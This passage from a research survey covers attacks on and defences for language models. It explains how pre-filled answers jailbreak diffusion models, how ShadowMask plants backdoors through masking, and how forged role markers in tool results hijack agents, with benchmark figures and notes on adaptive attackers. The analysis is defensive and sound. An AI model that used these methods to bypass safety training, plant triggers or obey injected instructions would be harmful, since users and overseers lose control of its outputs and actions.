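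On SST, Zeng and colleagues tried masking the words to which a language model assigns the lowest probability, since an attacker is more likely to have put them there. Accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 11.4% to 22.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.4%. The certificate doesn't cover this version, because it assumes every set of words is equally likely to stay visible regardless of what the attacker writes.

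### Defences that need only one copy

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *[MASK] Insertion*, proposed a defence, MI4D, that needs much less computation. It adds [MASK] tokens to each text during training and use, without removing any words. It needs no extra training examples, and Hu and colleagues report that it takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Across three datasets and four attacks, they report average accuracy 3.2 to 11.1 points higher than that of six other defences.

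Because MI4D keeps every word, the attacker's words can still influence the result. *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Wangli Yang, Jie Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to remove them. During training, the software inserts [MASK] tokens equal to 30% of each text's length at the start of the text. When the classifier is in use, the software instead masks the 30% of the text's tokens that were rarest in the training data, on the assumption that these include misspellings and odd synonyms. The classifier then runs once on the masked text.

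The next table gives Wangli Yang and colleagues' results on AG. TextFooler is an older attack that picks synonyms from a fixed set of word vectors.

| Defence | Masks in training | Masks in use | Copies | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 1 | 92.8% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| RanMASK | Replace random words | Replace random words | Many | 92.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
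| MI4D | Added | Added | 1 | 93.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Defensive dual masking | Added at the start | Replace the rarest words | 1 | 92.8% | 82.3% | 84.2% |

The order under BERT-Attack was the same on a set of short film reviews, with 8.7% for no defence, 16.8% for RanMASK, 40.8% for MI4D and 62.6% for dual masking.

The ranking is less certain than these differences suggest, because at least part of the table compares different models or settings. The dual-masking classifier is based on BERT, but the figures without a defence match those that Zeng and colleagues obtained with RoBERTa. The RanMASK figures also differ from those in Zeng and colleagues' paper, where 90% masking gave at most 46.3% under BERT-Attack and at least 42.7% under TextFooler.

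It is also unclear which classifier the attacks targeted. Wangli Yang and colleagues describe the test texts as 1,000 samples "that were successfully attacked". If the attacks were first run against an unprotected classifier, the defended one had an easier task than if the attacks had targeted it directly. Li and colleagues found that other models were still 71% to 87% accurate on IMDB reviews altered to fool one model, even without any defence.

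Wangli Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that masking a suspicious word brings the classifier's [CLS] vector closer, on average, to its value before the attack. The proof assumes that this vector is equally likely to fall anywhere between the vectors of the words it draws on, but a trained model puts it at a particular point. It also assumes that the vector of the attacker's word is far enough from those of the rest of the text, so it may not apply to a well-chosen synonym. The test results are better evidence for the method than the proof. Yang and colleagues say in the preprint's abstract that the method also protects large language models, but the paper contains no results for them. The journal *Computational Linguistics* published a longer version in March 2026.

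### Classifiers that never learned to read masked text

An existing classifier needs further training before it can use these defences. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include news stories with 90% of their words masked, so RanMASK trains the classifier on masked copies. A left-to-right model would usually also need a new mask token.

Dual masking doesn't fully solve this mismatch. Its training texts contain [MASK] tokens but keep all their words, whereas in use the masks replace words in the middle of a sentence. The classifier therefore learns to handle the token but not the missing information. Even so, clean accuracy on AG was 92.8% both with and without the defence, which is surprising because masking the rarest tokens could easily remove a name or technical term that identifies the topic.

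### Attackers who know about the defence

Wangli Yang and colleagues tested four standard attacks, none of them designed to get around dual masking. An attacker who knew the rule could restrict replacements to common words, which the software would not mask. Adding a few harmless rare words might also help, because the software masks a fixed share of the text and would mask those first. Accuracy above 80% under standard attacks gives little indication of how the defence would perform against either approach.

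Zeng and colleagues also used three existing attacks guided by the classifier's scores. But the simple form of RanMASK's bound doesn't depend on the attack method, because it counts every copy that shows a changed word as a lost vote. On AG, BERT-Attack changed an average of six or seven words per story to fool an unprotected BERT, already more than the five words in RanMASK's best certificate.

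## The use of [MASK] in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models learn from the start to recover text at every level of masking, so they can process heavily masked text without the extra training that ordinary text classifiers need.

### Training on a random share of masks

BERT's training chooses a fixed 15% of each text for prediction. In masked diffusion, the training program draws a new share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 each time and replaces each token with [MASK] with probability $\lambda$. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, give the loss as

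$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i \in M} \log q_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_\lambda)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is the original text, $x_\lambda$ is the masked version, $M$ is the set of masked positions, and $q_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the original token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, shares and random choices of mask.

The factor $1/\lambda$ keeps heavily masked texts from dominating training. In a text of 100 tokens, $\lambda = 0.1$ produces about 10 masks, and each prediction has a weight of 10. If $\lambda = 0.9$, there are about 90 masks, and each prediction has a weight of about 1.1. The total weight is therefore about 100 in both cases.

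Training for chat masks only the answer and leaves the user's prompt intact, as Chengzhong Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. When the share of masked answer tokens is close to 1, the input resembles an answer the model has not started, and when it is close to 0, an almost finished one.

### From a row of masks to an answer

To generate an answer, the software puts a row of [MASK] tokens after the prompt. It has to choose the length of the row in advance. At each step, the model predicts a token for every mask in a single pass, and the software picks some of the positions to fill. If the answer is shorter than the row, the model fills the leftover positions with end tokens.

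The rule for picking positions is called the decoding strategy. The software can go from left to right, pick at random, or pick the positions where the model is most confident. In standard decoding, a token stays in place once the software has written it.

Suppose someone asks which pet would suit a small flat, and the answer has seven token positions. The table shows an invented example, first with no position fixed and then with "tank" placed in the fifth position before decoding starts.

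| Step | Nothing fixed | "tank" fixed in the fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] | [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] tank [MASK] [MASK] |
| 1 | A [MASK] needs [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] space | A [MASK] [MASK] a tank [MASK] [MASK] |
| 2 | A cat needs [MASK] little [MASK] space | A fish in a tank [MASK] [MASK] |
| 3 | A cat needs very little floor space | A fish in a tank works well |

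Without "tank" in the sequence, the model might give "cat" a probability of 50% and "fish" 10% at the second position. With "tank" fixed three positions later, "fish" might rise to 80% and "cat" fall to 1%. Through attention, a fixed word can affect the prediction at every remaining [MASK], whether the mask comes before or after the word.

### Who can fix part of an answer

Researchers most often test LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, its further-trained version LLaDA 1.5, and Dream, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained starting from a Qwen model's weights. LLaDA 2.0 extends the method to 100 billion parameters, and MMaDA also handles images. The weights of these models are public, so anyone who downloads them can write text into the answer before decoding starts.

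On a hosted service, users could do this only if the service accepts a partly written answer or its tokenizer turns a typed mask marker into the reserved id. Jeung and colleagues classify mask-token attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker has access to the model's internals. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) includes the same kind of attack but assumes that the attacker can only send prompts. This assumption holds if typed markers become reserved ids, as they do by default in Transformers for registered special tokens. A service that splits typed markers into subwords would block the attack through prompts, but its users could then no longer mark gaps for the model to fill.

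The safety tests described below all used open-weight models. Their success rates therefore don't reveal how exposed any commercial service is.

### Why a partly filled answer gets past refusal training

Template-based attacks such as DIJA exploit this flexibility by giving the model a partly completed answer to finish. They often work on models that would refuse the same request if the answer started fully masked.

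Jeung and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing safety-trained versions of LLaDA with the base model, which has had no such training. They took 150 harmful prompts and had the base model write a harmful answer to each. Then they rebuilt each answer one token at a time and measured, before each token, how far the two models' predictions for that position differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

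$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p$ is the safety-trained model's probability for each vocabulary entry $v$ and $q$ is the base model's. It is zero when the predictions are identical.

The safety-trained model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's in the earliest steps, but the difference shrank quickly, whether the model unmasked tokens from left to right, at random, or in order of confidence. Once part of a harmful answer was in place, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as the base model did. Earlier research had found the same weakness in left-to-right models, where safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply.

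Some of this decline would probably happen even if the safety training had no weakness. As an answer fills up, the surrounding words leave fewer plausible choices for each gap, so any two competent models will tend to agree. Experiments that change the answer and then check the result are better evidence of a weakness.

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Guoli Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fixed a short phrase in a 128-token answer to a harmful request before decoding started. The phrase either agreed to help or refused, and they placed it at one of several positions. The table shows the percentage of answers that a separate safety model judged harmful.

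| Model | Fixed phrase | None | At the start | A quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained | Agrees | 1.3 | 93.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream, safety-trained | Agrees | 1.9 | 74.1 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA, base | Refuses | 86.3 | 7.7 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream, base | Refuses | 66.5 | 10.9 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

A few fixed words undid LLaDA's safety training in most cases, and a few others made an untrained model much safer. Guoli Wang and colleagues conclude that text committed early affects safety wherever it appears in the answer. That fits LLaDA well, but in Dream a phrase in the second half of the answer had only a small effect, so position matters more than their summary suggests.

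They also varied when refusal words were added. At a chosen step, if a refusal word such as "sorry" was the model's top prediction for any position in the answer, the software wrote it in immediately. Doing this in the first few steps made the base models safer, but after about the eighth step it made little difference. In ordinary decoding, the two refusal words they tracked also appeared mostly within the first 8% of steps.

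In 98% of LLaDA's harmful answers, a refusal word was the top prediction at one of the first 16 positions at some point, but the software filled it in only 4.1% of the time. This refusal signal lasted about 7 steps on average in harmful answers and 21 in safe ones. In the harmful cases, other words overtook the refusal before the software filled that position.

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as an energy barrier between harmful and safe answers. An attack can disguise the request so that decoding doesn't start on the safe side, or it can intervene partway through decoding and push the answer across the barrier. This distinction is useful because a defence that checks only the prompt may catch the disguise but miss the intervention.

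### Training the model to end harmful text

Jeung and colleagues' remedy, also called A2D, trains the model to refuse at any position and any step. It masks a random share of a harmful answer and makes the end token the correct prediction at every mask. For safe answers, including refusals of harmful requests, the correct prediction is still the original word. Because the masked share varies from almost nothing to everything, the model is trained to stop even when most of a harmful answer is already there.

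They trained on 30,000 examples, starting from models whose developers had already given them safety training. The table shows the results, as percentages, for the template attack and the average over five kinds of attack. "Refusal training" means further training on ordinary refusals of harmful requests.

| Model | Template attack, original | Template attack, refusal training | Template attack, A2D | All attacks, original | All attacks, A2D |
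|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 82.9 | 79.6 | 1.3 | 60.2 | 6.8 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 82.7 | 80.6 | 3.5 | 58.4 | 9.1 |
| Dream | 84.4 | 85.4 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 |

Ordinary refusal training barely helped against the template attack, which fits the explanation that such training mostly affects the first steps. A2D held up under five decoding strategies and when Jeung and colleagues supplied a nearly complete harmful answer with one sentence missing. On Dream, this last attack never succeeded against A2D but succeeded more than 60% of the time against the other training methods.

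The method worked less well against attacks that disguise the request. On LLaDA, an attack that rewrites the prompt automatically still succeeded 12.3% of the time, and one that nests the request in a harmless-looking task succeeded 16.7%. The model must first recognize these requests as harmful, and the end token doesn't help it do that.

A2D had little effect on capability. LLaDA's average on general-knowledge and reasoning tests went from 66.6 to 66.2, its mathematics score from 41.4 to 40.6, and its programming score from 32.6 to 35.0. Dream lost 0.8 points on the general tests and 1.3 in mathematics, and its programming score stayed the same. The choice of the end token as the refusal token helps explain this, because these models already write long runs of end tokens to fill unused space. When Jeung and colleagues used the word "the" instead, the defence worked almost as well, but the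 score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 55.7, compared with 63.2 with the end token.

The results on over-refusal are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. A2D complied with every request in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. On the 70 longest harmless prompts from another test, OR-Bench, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1% and Dream's from 14.3% to 12.9%, while LLaDA 1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. With only 70 prompts, the largest change is six answers, so these differences could easily be noise. Dream refused 60 of the 70 prompts even before A2D was applied, which is a bigger problem than any of these changes.

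A2D also provides a warning signal: the probability of the end token rises when harmful text appears, and software can monitor it at every step. To reject a prompt early, the software checks this probability only at the leftmost mask in the first step, because a short harmless answer such as "okay" also has end tokens at later positions. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA 1.5 rejected harmful prompts six times faster and wrongly refused 1.6% of XSTest. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made rejection 19.3 times faster, with somewhat more wrong refusals.

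### Defences that leave the weights alone

Developers can also try to protect a model without retraining it. Guoli Wang and colleagues changed the decoding rule to fill in a refusal word early if its signal lasts three steps and is stronger than the signal for words of agreement. On Dream, this roughly halved the success rate of template attacks on the HarmBench set of harmful requests, but the gains on LLaDA were small. The method depends on a refusal signal that is often weak during successful attacks.

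*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) describes a method for preventing harmful answers. At each step, the software uses the model's internal vectors to estimate how harmful the text looks. It then shifts the vectors at the masked positions toward those typical of a refusal, with a larger shift when the estimate is higher. Once the first quarter of the answer has been generated, a small classifier checks it. If it looks unsafe, the software masks 80% of the prompt, masks that quarter of the answer again, and regenerates it.

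Much of the benefit seems to come from masking the prompt. On one test set, 63.4% of template attacks on LLaDA succeeded against the full method, compared with 82.0% without prompt masking and 73.5% without steering. In a test on Dream, masking the whole prompt instead of 60% of it lowered attack success from 77.9% to 26.5%. But when masking removes the request from the model's input, the answer may be harmless only because it is unrelated to the request. The refusal rate on harmless prompts, which rose from 13.2% to 17.0%, wouldn't reveal this problem, because an irrelevant answer isn't a refusal.

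ReFuse, by Hazimeh and colleagues, decides before the model writes anything. One linear classifier reads the average of the model's vectors at the prompt's tokens, and another reads the average at the masked answer positions. ReFuse combines their scores,

$$s = \lambda\, p_{\text{prompt}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{answer}}$$

and refuses if $s$ reaches a set threshold. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the prompt score and has nothing to do with the share of masks in training.

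The masked positions contain information that the prompt classifier misses. On LLaDA, 63.4% of template attacks got past the prompt classifier and led to a harmful answer, compared with 6.3% for the answer classifier. The prompt classifier was much better on automatically rewritten requests, letting through 1.7% compared with the answer classifier's 30.0%. Combining the two classifiers lowered the average success rate over nine attacks from 63.3% without a defence to 3.3%. LLaDA's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. Dream was harder to protect, and 87.2% of the attacks that nest a request in a harmless-looking task still succeeded.

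The next table shows template-attack success, in percent, before and after each defence. The figures for the two decoding methods are from HarmBench.

| Defence | What it changes | LLaDA before | LLaDA after | Dream before | Dream after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | Weights | 82.9 | 1.3 | 84.4 | 0.0 | Jeung and colleagues |
| Early commitment of refusals | Decoding | 40.5 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 12.8 | Guoli Wang and colleagues |
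| Steering with remasking | Decoding | 86.4 | 64.1 | 46.5 | 44.5 | Lee and colleagues |
| ReFuse | Filter before decoding | 97.1 | 8.6 | 94.3 | 22.9 | Hazimeh and colleagues |

The starting rates for LLaDA range from 40.5% to 97.1%, although all four teams used the same kind of attack on the same model. The teams used different decoding settings and different judges of what counts as harmful. The table therefore shows how much each defence helped in its own test, but the "after" columns can't be used to rank the defences. Still, the gap between A2D and the two decoding methods is too wide to come from differences in judging alone, since A2D removed nearly all of the attack's success and steering removed about a quarter on LLaDA.

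Reported results for DiffuGuard, an earlier defence that repairs suspicious passages and changes which tokens the software keeps, show why such comparisons need caution. In Hazimeh and colleagues' tests, it lowered Dream's average attack success from 44.3% to 19.7%. Lee and colleagues found that it raised Dream's average on HarmBench from 21.3% to 43.4%. The sets of attacks differ, but the results conflict on whether the defence helps at all.

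Only ReFuse has much evidence on how it holds up against an attacker who adapts to it. Hazimeh and colleagues let a program that rewrites harmful prompts use ReFuse's score to search for wordings that scored lower. After nine rounds, it had succeeded on 11.1% of its goals. The ordinary version of the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time, though the adaptive figure counts a goal as a success if any of many rewrites worked. They didn't test an attacker who can directly compute how each change to the prompt affects the classifiers.

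The main tests of the two decoding methods use existing attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence. Jeung and colleagues' missing-sentence test is more demanding, but it targets shallow safety training in general rather than the end token. An attacker running their own copy of an A2D model could forbid the end token, forcing the software to take the next most likely word. The main tests vary the decoding order and the amount of fixed text but don't include this attack, which wouldn't be possible through a service that keeps control of decoding.

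### Backdoors planted through the masking process

All of these attacks use a model as its developer released it. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes ShadowMask, a method that requires control of the training process because it plants a backdoor by changing how training corrupts the text.

In normal training, a hidden token always becomes [MASK]. In ShadowMask's poisoned examples, it becomes the trigger token with probability $\rho$ and [MASK] otherwise. The original text in these examples is the output the attacker wants, and the model has to recover it from both kinds of placeholder. The model thus learns to treat the trigger almost as a second mask token, which it replaces with the attacker's text. Training on clean examples is unchanged.

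For a small model trained from scratch, poisoning 0.1% of the training examples made the attack succeed almost 100% of the time. Adding the trigger and the target text without changing the masking worked poorly even when 1% of the examples were poisoned. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA with ShadowMask, the backdoor worked every time. The backdoored model answered 82.0% of ordinary questions well, compared with 85.3% after clean fine-tuning, a difference that few users would notice.

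Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Randomly deleting less than 10% of the prompt's tokens left the success rate above 90% in most cases, and deleting more made even a clean model's answers much worse. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered the success rate only from 100% to 94.9%. The trigger in that test was an emoji, and a paraphrase that kept it would leave the backdoor working. BadDLM, another 2026 attack, also plants its backdoor through the masking process. Both attacks reportedly survive further training on clean data.

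Chengzhong Wang and colleagues developed a defence, UNMASK, that uses the model's own ability to fill gaps. It masks one prompt token at a time, as attackers do to find a classifier's most important words, and measures how much the predictions for the fully masked answer change. A large change alone isn't suspicious, because the main subject of a question should affect the answer. So UNMASK also checks how well the token fits the prompt:

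$$\text{independence} = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

Here $c$ is the probability the model gives the token when the rest of the prompt is visible, and $m$ is its probability when the whole prompt is masked. In an invented example, if the model gives "garden" 20% in a question about plants and 0.1% with everything masked, the word's independence score is about 0.005. An out-of-place word that gets 0.001% in context and 0.01% with everything masked scores about 0.91. UNMASK multiplies this score by the token's effect on the answer and flags the prompt if any token's result exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts.

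Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The best of seven defences adapted from other kinds of model caught 54.8%. UNMASK took less than a second per prompt because it needs only one decoding step.

After finding the trigger, UNMASK can remove the backdoor. A frozen copy of the model predicts answers to 512 ordinary prompts without the trigger, and UNMASK trains a second copy to make the same predictions when the trigger is present. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same. Removal depends on identifying the trigger correctly, which UNMASK did more than 99% of the time on average.

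Chengzhong Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who try to avoid detection. One trained the backdoor so that the trigger would have less effect on the model's first predictions, the effect UNMASK measures, but this cut the backdoor's success from 82% to 6%. Using common words as triggers didn't avoid detection, and using triggers of several tokens avoided it only in some settings. These results are encouraging, but the first of these attacks was tested on only one task and model. The lead researchers behind ShadowMask and BadDLM are also among UNMASK's developers, so a test by an outside team, with a backdoor the developers haven't seen, would better measure how well UNMASK works.

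## Forged role markers in chat models and agents

Forging a role marker requires much less access than planting a backdoor. An attacker only has to put text where a chat model will read it, such as on a web page, in an email or in the subject line of a bank transfer.

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a single question to a chat model as

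$$x = (b,\; r_1,\; m,\; e,\; b,\; r_2)$$

The pieces follow one another in that order. The marker $b$ starts a turn, $e$ ends it, and $m$ is the user's message. The names $r_1$ and $r_2$ stand for the user and the assistant. The model's reply is the text it predicts after $r_2$. Longer conversations add turns of the same form, and in an agent some messages are tool results.

Whoever writes $m$ can put anything in it, including role markers. With default settings, the tokenizer usually gives a forged marker the same reserved id as a genuine one. If a web page contains an end-of-turn marker, a start-of-turn marker and the name of another role, the model therefore receives much the same sequence as if the software had closed the tool's turn and opened a new one. The words that follow appear to come from the system or the user, whose instructions rank above a tool's.

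*ChatBug* was an early description of the general problem that the model has to follow the template but the user doesn't. Jiang and colleagues studied jailbreaks in which the user tampers with the format or writes the first words of the model's reply. When they asked eight models for harmful answers directly, a moderation model classified 0% to 23% of the answers as harmful. The most effective kind of tampering raised this to between 36% and 95%, depending on the model.

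### Two benchmarks for hijacked agents

Studies of forged markers in agents mostly use two benchmarks from 2024. One of them, InjecAgent, gives the agent a user's task and a prepared tool result that contains the attacker's instruction. The instruction is to take a harmful action in 510 cases and to hand over the user's private data in 544. An attack succeeds if the agent then calls the attacker's tool.

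AgentDojo tests agents on complete tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office accounts. It has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, each of which combines a task with an attack. After the tools have run, a program checks whether the attacker's goal was reached and whether the agent also completed the user's task. This makes AgentDojo harder for an attacker, because the agent has to carry out the attacker's instruction correctly, not just start on it.

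Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) used both benchmarks in *ChatInject* to measure how much a forged template helps an attack. In one example, a user asks an agent for their total spending in March, and the subject line of a transaction contains an instruction to change the user's password. The researchers put such instructions into tool results either as plain text or in forged system and user turns written in the target model's own template. The table shows attack success in percent.

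| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged turns | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 5.18% of the time on average with plain text and 32.05% with forged turns. On InjecAgent, the averages were 15.13% and 45.90%. The agents also completed fewer of the users' own tasks on AgentDojo, about 33% on average instead of 46%.

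The attack success rate against Grok-2 hardly changed on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because Grok-2's template separates roles only lightly, which leaves an attacker little to imitate. That doesn't explain why the rate rose by 13 points on AgentDojo, almost as much as it did for Llama 4.

A forged turn differs from plain text in both its wording and its token ids, so these results can't show which one the model responds to. When Chang and colleagues replaced the template's letters with look-alike characters, success on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as with plain text. But as Zhan and colleagues point out, look-alike characters also change both the text and the ids.

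### Changing the ids and keeping the text

Zhan and colleagues separated the two by giving a model the same characters in different encodings. Their forged block closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and then reopens a user turn. They tested it in four conditions:

| Condition | Forged markers in the text | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Genuine spelling | Reserved ids |
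| Split | Genuine spelling | Ordinary subwords |
| Matched | Genuine spelling | Reserved ids, plus extra tokens elsewhere in the tool result |
| Plaintext | None, only role labels in plain words | Ordinary subwords |

The matched condition controls for the extra tokens that splitting adds, because a longer or oddly divided input might weaken the attack by itself. The researchers kept the reserved ids and broke ordinary words at the start of the tool result into unusually small pieces until the token count equalled that of the split condition. The identity gap is the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between these two conditions:

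$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

Both conditions have the same text and the same number of tokens. The odd word pieces occur only in the matched condition, so if they weaken the attack, the formula understates the effect of the reserved ids.

The table gives InjecAgent success rates in percent, averaged over repeated runs on 400 cases of each type. Seed-OSS-36B is an open-weight model from ByteDance.

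| Model | Attack | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plaintext | Identity gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.5 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.3 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
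| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |

On three of the four model families, using reserved ids instead of subwords raises the forged block's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On Llama 3.1, the block succeeds 98.2% of the time with reserved ids and 39.7% with subwords. The subword version succeeds less often on that model than an instruction with no markers. Extra tokens alone changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points.

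Zhan and colleagues found similar gaps when they used new samples of cases and a second inference engine. Identical runs can give different outcomes because the server groups requests differently and rounding errors accumulate, so they accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

They also moved the extra tokens next to the forged markers, in case disruption there weakened the attack. This made a difference only on Llama 3.1, where placing them right after the first marker lowered the gap for harmful actions from 58 to 44 points. Some of Llama's gap may therefore come from disruption near the marker, but most of it remains.

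The role named in the forged turn usually made little difference. Replacing "system" with "user" changed the gap by less than 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1. On GLM-4.5, the same change lowered the gap from 59 to 34 points, because the subword version of a forged user turn worked much better than the subword version of a forged system turn.

### Reasoning can help the attacker

Qwen3-8B seems at first to be an exception, since it acts on forged markers almost as often when they are encoded as subwords as when they are special tokens. The gap is only 8 points for harmful actions, and there is no clear gap for data theft.

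Qwen3 normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, success in the split condition fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved ids rose slightly, so the gap widened from 8.1 to 49.8 percentage points. In a version of the test that ran both settings together, the share of subword prompts that led to no tool call rose from 25% to 64%.

Reasoning made the subword attack about twice as successful, although developers often expect it to make a model more careful. Apparently the model can infer from the text that a new turn is supposed to have begun, but only by reasoning. With the reserved id, it acts on the instruction without reasoning first.

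The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern less strongly. Its gap was 17.6 points with reasoning and 34.7 without. On GLM-4.5 the gap hardly changed, but it had little room to widen because subword success was already about 12% with reasoning on.

### Replacing the vector at the marker

Zhan and colleagues next replaced only the input vector at each forged marker. They tried three replacements: the average of the marker's subword vectors, the vector of the most similar ordinary token, and the vector of a different reserved token. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, on all 510 harmful-action cases.

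| Input at each marker position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own vector | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| Average of its subword vectors | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Vector of the nearest ordinary token | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| Vector of another reserved token | 96.1 | 86.9 |
| No replacement, marker split into subwords | 39.8 | 78.2 |

On Llama 3.1, an ordinary token's vector works as well as the reserved token's, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular token id. Averaging the vectors of the right subwords recovers only part of the effect. The Qwen3-8B results are less informative because only 6 points separate the reserved markers from the subwords.

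Zhan and colleagues attribute the effect to training, where role markers appear only at genuine turn boundaries. The replacement test supports this only in part, because the other reserved token used on Llama 3.1 kept nearly the whole effect even though it marks a call to a built-in tool and doesn't open a turn. Any control-like vector at that position may be enough, with the model inferring the rest, including the new speaker's role, from the surrounding text. Nobody has tested this version of the explanation.

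There is better evidence that the preference comes from instruction tuning, which strengthened it in all three model pairs that Zhan and colleagues compared. The table shows how much the reserved ids raised the score of the attacker's tool relative to the user's.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
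| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

None of the untuned models clearly favoured the reserved marker, and two did the opposite. After tuning, all three favoured it. A difference of 7.82 multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool by about 2,500, while 0.33 multiplies them by 1.4.

However, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size, which is hard to compare across models. Seed-OSS-36B has the smallest difference after tuning, yet its identity gap for harmful actions is 58.6 points. The test made every model start a tool call in Qwen's format, which Seed-OSS doesn't normally use, and skipped the earlier decision of whether to call a tool.

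### Smaller gaps in complete tasks

On AgentDojo, the identity gaps were 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B, over 409 combinations of user task and attack. Zhan and colleagues also ran a second set of 224 combinations with two more models, and every combination of model and domain that they tested had a positive gap. Six of the ten gaps were significant in every run. These are some of the results, with success in percent:

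| Model and domain | Matched | Split | Identity gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 30.2 | 4.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 23.6 | 18.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, banking | 19.1 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, Slack | 18.0 | 2.7 | 15.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, travel | 3.9 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

The gaps are smaller than on InjecAgent largely because the attack succeeds less often to begin with, and an attack that works 19% of the time can't lose 58 points. In relative terms, splitting the markers reduced the attack's success rate by 65% on Llama 3.1 in banking and by 84% on Qwen3-8B in travel. On InjecAgent, it had reduced the success rate of the harmful-action attack on Qwen3-8B by only about a tenth. A model's responses to the two encodings may therefore differ little in a single step but greatly over a complete task.

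The evidence for Llama 3.1 is narrow. Zhan and colleagues tested it only in banking because it completed few tasks in the other domains, and they limited it to one tool call per turn because its template doesn't allow more.

### Do models respond to the token or to the syntax?

Researchers disagree about whether the reserved ids matter. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) altered a forged template in several ways and measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would make the attacker's tool call. They used only cases where the original template had worked and an ordinary injection had failed.

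| Change to the forged template | Probability of the attacker's call |
|---|---|
| None | 100.00% |
| Role markers split into single characters | 99.99% |
| Angle brackets written as HTML codes | 46.29% |
| Brackets removed | 0.05% |
| Whole template removed | 0.00% |

Splitting the markers had almost no effect, but removing the brackets stopped the attack. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model responds to text that looks like tags and that the attack doesn't depend on special tokens. They say success stays high with HTML codes, although that change more than halved the probability.

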